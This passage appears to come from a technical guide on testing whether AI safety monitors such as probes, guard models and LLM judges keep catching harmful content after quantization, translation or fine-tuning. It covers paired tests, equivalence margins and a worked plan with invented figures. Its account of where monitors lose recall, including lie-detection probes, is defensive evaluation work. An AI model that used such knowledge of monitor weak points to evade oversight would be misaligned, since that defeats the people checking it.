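| All ten paraphrases of a few replies flip | 2% |
| Each paraphrase flips independently | 18% |
| No reply has more than one flip | 20% |

Reporting both the rate per paraphrase and the rate per set shows readers whether a monitor is unstable on a few cases or slightly unstable on all of them.

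### A paired test

Suppose a monitor reads 400 harmful cases before and after a change to the model.

| | Caught after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught before** | 332 | 16 |
| **Missed before** | 6 | 46 |

Recall falls from 87% to 84.5%. Only the 22 cases whose verdict changed carry information about whether this drop is real. If the change had no effect on recall, losses and gains would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The probability of at least 16 losses among 22 flips would be

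P = [C(22,16) + C(22,17) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 0.026

This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for detecting damage to compressed models. Here it gives fairly strong evidence of a real loss. A test that treated the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of cases would give a probability of about 0.16 and fail to detect the loss. The paired test is more sensitive because most cases are easy or hard in both conditions, and pairing removes that shared variation.

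The direction of the flips matters more than their number. When Kübler and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-8B's weights and activations in an 8-bit format, 8.7% of its scores flipped but its accuracy didn't fall. When they also used 8 bits for its attention calculations and its stored results from earlier text, 9.0% flipped and accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a clearly significant loss. Anyone testing a monitor should run the paired test separately on harmful and harmless cases, so that extra false alarms can't cancel out missed dangers.

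### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A test with too few cases can miss a serious loss. Suppose a smaller test has only 60 harmful cases, of which the monitor loses four and gains two. McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.34, so the drop isn't significant. But the data are also consistent with a much larger drop. With b losses, c gains and N cases, an approximate 95% upper limit on the drop in recall is

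(b − c)/N + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

| Harmful cases | Lost | Gained | Drop in recall | McNemar probability | Upper limit on the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 points | 0.34 | 10.0 points |
| 400 | 16 | 6 | 2.5 points | 0.03 | 4.4 points |

In an equivalence test, the operator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and assumes that the change causes at least that much loss unless the data rule this out. The monitor passes only if the upper limit on the loss is below the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the larger test passes even though it found a significant loss, because that loss is small enough to accept. The smaller test fails despite finding no significant difference. The approximation is poor with only six flips, so a real test of that size would need an exact method.

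The operator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that the monitor happens to meet. A practical way to choose the margin is to convert it into missed cases. If a service receives 200 harmful requests a day, a 5-point margin allows up to ten more of them to be missed.

This test limits losses of recall. An operator who also cares about rising false alarms needs a second margin for them, and one who wants stable verdicts on individual cases needs a margin for excess flips. Weng and colleagues set their threshold for excess flips at 5% in advance, and chose 300 records from one benchmark to have a better than 85% chance of detecting an excess that large. But the null hypothesis of their significance test is that there are no excess flips, so passing the test doesn't prove that a judge is invariant. To prove that, the upper limit on the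 judge's excess flips would also have to be below 5%.

The margin and the expected flip rate determine how many cases the test needs. For an 80% chance of passing when the change causes no real loss, the number of pairs is roughly

N = 6.2 × d / m²

where d is the share of verdicts that flip in either direction and m is the margin. With 5% flips and a 5-point margin, this gives 124 harmful pairs. A 2-point margin requires 775. If 20% of verdicts flip, as they might after translation, even the 5-point margin requires about 500.

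### When 840 results count as 28

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Cases that share a model, an update or a source text tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent cases.

None of the 840 quantization cells in Duan's experiments was an operational failure, which meant a final AUROC below 0.70. If the true failure rate were p and the cells were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cells would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

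p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The limit would be 0.4% if the 840 cells were independent. But they came from only 28 combinations of model, monitor and update. Duan ran each combination at six layers, with five probes per layer trained on overlapping samples of the same data. If each combination counts as one observation, the limit rises to about 10%.

The right figure probably lies between these two. A standard correction for groups of equal size is

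effective sample size = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

where g is the number of observations per group, here 30, and ρ is the correlation within a group. If ρ is 0.1, the 840 cells are worth about 215 independent ones, and the limit is 1.4%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 54, and the limit is 5.4%. Because there were no failures, the failure counts themselves can't be used to estimate ρ.

The number of independent observations also depends on the claim. Duan tested two models, so a claim about models in general rests on only two observations, and the same formula gives a limit of 78%. Likewise, a company that runs 500 prompts through one compressed model learns a lot about that model but little about the next one it compresses.

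When a test includes several paraphrases of each case, the results for those paraphrases are not independent. The tester can account for this with a clustered bootstrap, as Weng and colleagues did, which draws whole cases at random with replacement and keeps all versions of a case together. Repeating the draw thousands of times gives a range for the flip rate that reflects the number of separate cases rather than the number of paraphrases.

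### Separating monitor errors from changed behaviour

When the alarm rate changes after an update, the tester can separate monitor errors from changed behaviour by first rerunning the text used before the update, then running newly generated text.

For a probe, this means feeding stored conversations from the old model to both models and comparing the scores. The text and its label stay fixed, so any difference comes from the activations. The new model then writes its own replies to the same prompts, and the probe scores those. Suppose it gives these alarm rates:

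| | Read by the old model | Read by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's replies | 5% | 5% |
| New model's replies | 8% | 8% |

The totals are the same whichever model reads the replies, so the extra alarms come from what the new model writes. If the old model had flagged only 5% of the new replies, the new model's activations would be the likelier cause. In both cases, reviewers have to label a sample of the new replies because, as in the earlier alarm-rate example, more alarms can mean more misbehaviour or more false alarms.

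Checking whether a lie-detection probe still catches a new model lying requires newly generated and labelled lies from that model. A new model that reads an old model's lie hasn't itself decided to lie, so the probe may have nothing to detect. Tests on stored text can still show whether the probe's scores have changed.

An unchanged guard model should give the same verdicts on the same stored text, apart from noise. If it doesn't, something in the monitoring setup has changed. Perhaps a provider has replaced the model behind its service. Once the tester has ruled out such changes, any difference in verdicts on new replies comes from the monitored model's behaviour or style.

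### Combined changes and retests

A monitor can pass a separate test of each change and still fail when the changes occur together. Suppose harmful cases score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33. Suppose also that quantization lowers their scores by 0.5 and translation by 1.

| Condition | Recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, English | 95% | – |
| Quantized model, English | 88% | 7 points |
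| Original model, second language | 75% | 20 points |
| Quantized model, second language | 57% | 39 points |

Two shifts together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, because the first moves more cases close to the threshold and the second pushes them over it.

Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since two levels of precision, three adapters and five languages already make 30. It takes less work to test the exact configurations that users will receive, and to test the changes separately only if one of those configurations fails.

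A passed test also has a limited life. The table extends Duan's advice on when to recheck probes to other monitors and events.

| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a new adapter or a distilled student | The full test |
| Quantization | A spot check on stored pairs, then the full test if losses exceed the noise |
| A new language, or a new kind of document in the prompt | The full test on that kind of text |
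| A new guard model, judge or policy wording | Both versions on stored transcripts, with labels for every disagreement |
| New serving software or chips | The repeat-noise test |
| An unexplained change in the alarm rate | Labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged cases |

For frequent spot checks, a tester can keep only the cases most likely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose score never changed. Removing those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips that a 4-bit copy caused. The shorter set exaggerates the flip rate, so a tester can use it to detect damage but not to check whether recall stays within a margin. It could also miss a change that affects cases the monitor used to handle confidently.

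The operator needs a record of what the test covered to know when the test's results no longer apply. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that includes the model version, the audit date, the number of reruns and the rule for reading the judge's answer. For a probe, the record should also include the layer, the threshold and the number format of the model's weights.

### A worked plan for one probe

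The company from the opening example has a probe trained on English to detect harmful requests on Gemma 3 27B. It wants to use the probe on the 4-bit SEA-LION copy in Indonesia. It could follow the plan below, in which the results are invented for illustration.

1. **Change.** Test further training, 4-bit weights and Indonesian prompts together, because users will receive all three.
2. **Limits.** Before running anything, require recall to fall by less than 5 points and the false-positive rate on ordinary messages to stay below 2%. Allow false alarms on harmless look-alikes to rise by less than 5 points. Apply each limit to the upper end of the estimate.
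3. **Cases.** Translate 570 harmful prompts and 340 harmless look-alikes, with one version of each. If about 11% have translation problems, as in MultiJail, roughly 500 and 300 will remain. Collect 3,000 ordinary Indonesian messages.
4. **Labels.** Have two native speakers label every translation without seeing the English label. Drop pairs whose label changed and report how many there were. Remove any harmful messages from the ordinary set.
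5. **Noise.** Score all the English prompts twice on the original model, with different batch sizes. Investigate the setup if more than 0.1% of verdicts change.
6. **Current threshold.** Score the English prompts on the original model and the Indonesian ones on the new model.
7. **New threshold.** Use 1,500 of the ordinary messages to set the false-positive rate to 1%, then score the translated prompts and the other 1,500 messages.

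| | Original, English | New, current threshold | New, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, of 500 | 400 | 340 | 390 |
| Caught before, now missed | – | 70 | 28 |
| Missed before, now caught | – | 10 | 18 |
| Upper limit on the drop in recall | – | 14.8 points | 4.2 points |
| False alarms on 1,500 ordinary messages | 15 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms on 300 look-alikes | 24 | 15 | 30 |

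At the current threshold, the probe fails. Its false alarms fall, so an operator who watched only those might have thought it had improved. After the threshold is reset, recall passes, and so does the false-positive rate, which has an upper limit of 1.7%. On the look-alikes, the probe raises 16 new false alarms and clears 10 old ones, so the upper limit on the increase is 4.8 percentage points, just inside the margin.

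The company can therefore launch with the new threshold for Indonesian messages. If the probe had failed again, the company would next have tested the three changes one at a time, starting with the further training. This probe judges only the request, so the test doesn't need newly generated replies. A probe for harmful replies would need about 500 labelled harmful replies from SEA-LION itself. The company would have to repeat the test before adding Malay or installing AI Singapore's next release.
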